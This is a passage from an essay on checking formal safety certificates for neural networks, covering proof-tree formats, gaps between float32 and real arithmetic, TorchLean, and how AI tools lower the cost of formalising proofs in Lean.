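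A complete list of Farkas multipliers is more fragile, since it must cancel every variable exactly. In the active case of the example, a weight of −0.9 leaves a term 0.1x that the old multipliers don't cancel. Marabou's format is less fragile because the checker computes the multipliers for the variable bounds itself. Reusing a tree saves some of the search, but the checker must still check every leaf again. The saving depends on how far retraining moves the weights, and after training from scratch the old tree may be of little use.

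### Real numbers and the running program

Unlike a theorem about sphere packings, a claim about a deployed network has to hold for a floating-point program.

The example network happens to be safe. For any double x in [0, 1], the program's output is exactly right, because whenever x is at least 0.5, the format can store the results of both subtractions. This safety is lost in float32 if we add 2²³ to the first unit's input and subtract 2²³ from the output, a change like those Murray made to image networks. In real arithmetic the constants cancel, so the same tree proves the same claim. But float32 numbers between 2²³ and 2²⁴ are 1 apart, so at x = 0.6 the first unit outputs 2²³ + 1, and the final output is 1 or about 0.9, depending on the order of the additions. Both values violate the property.

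Outward rounding doesn't catch this if the checker uses a different number format from the program. Double precision can store 2²³ + 0.75 exactly, so a checker that rounds outward in double precision accepts the certificate. A checker that rounds outward in float32, adding in the same order as the program, can get an upper bound of 1 on the first leaf and reject it. A certificate must therefore state the number format and the order of operations to cover the program as it runs.

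*TorchLean* can make such statements precise. It can interpret one description of a network over real numbers, float32 or intervals, so a theorem can specify which it is about. But it treats the fast GPU routines that may run the network as external and doesn't prove them correct, so a proof about the float32 description applies to a GPU program only if those routines follow that description.

### The labour of formalisation

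Immler's solver took more than 43,000 lines of Isabelle, and few companies would pay for that much expert work on a checker, but AI has made this much less of an obstacle in 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's AI agents formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September, in some 13 million lines of code, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) links to instructions that let anyone with a subscription to a frontier AI model formally verify their own results.

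About 45% of the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, according to Xena, or about a third, according to Quanta Magazine. The three manuscripts that OpenAI had to withdraw over a sign error had no Lean code. But in about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that there was Lean code could easily assume it did.

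Someone still has to read the statement, which is a great deal of work for some theorems. Xena estimates that the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which another AI system has proved in Lean, rests on around 5,600 lines of definitions.

People have to read much less for a network checker. Its correctness theorem has the same form for every network: if the checker accepts the weights, region, property and tree, then the property holds. They have to read that theorem and its definitions once. For each new network, they only have to confirm that the region and property are the ones they want and that the weights match the deployed file.
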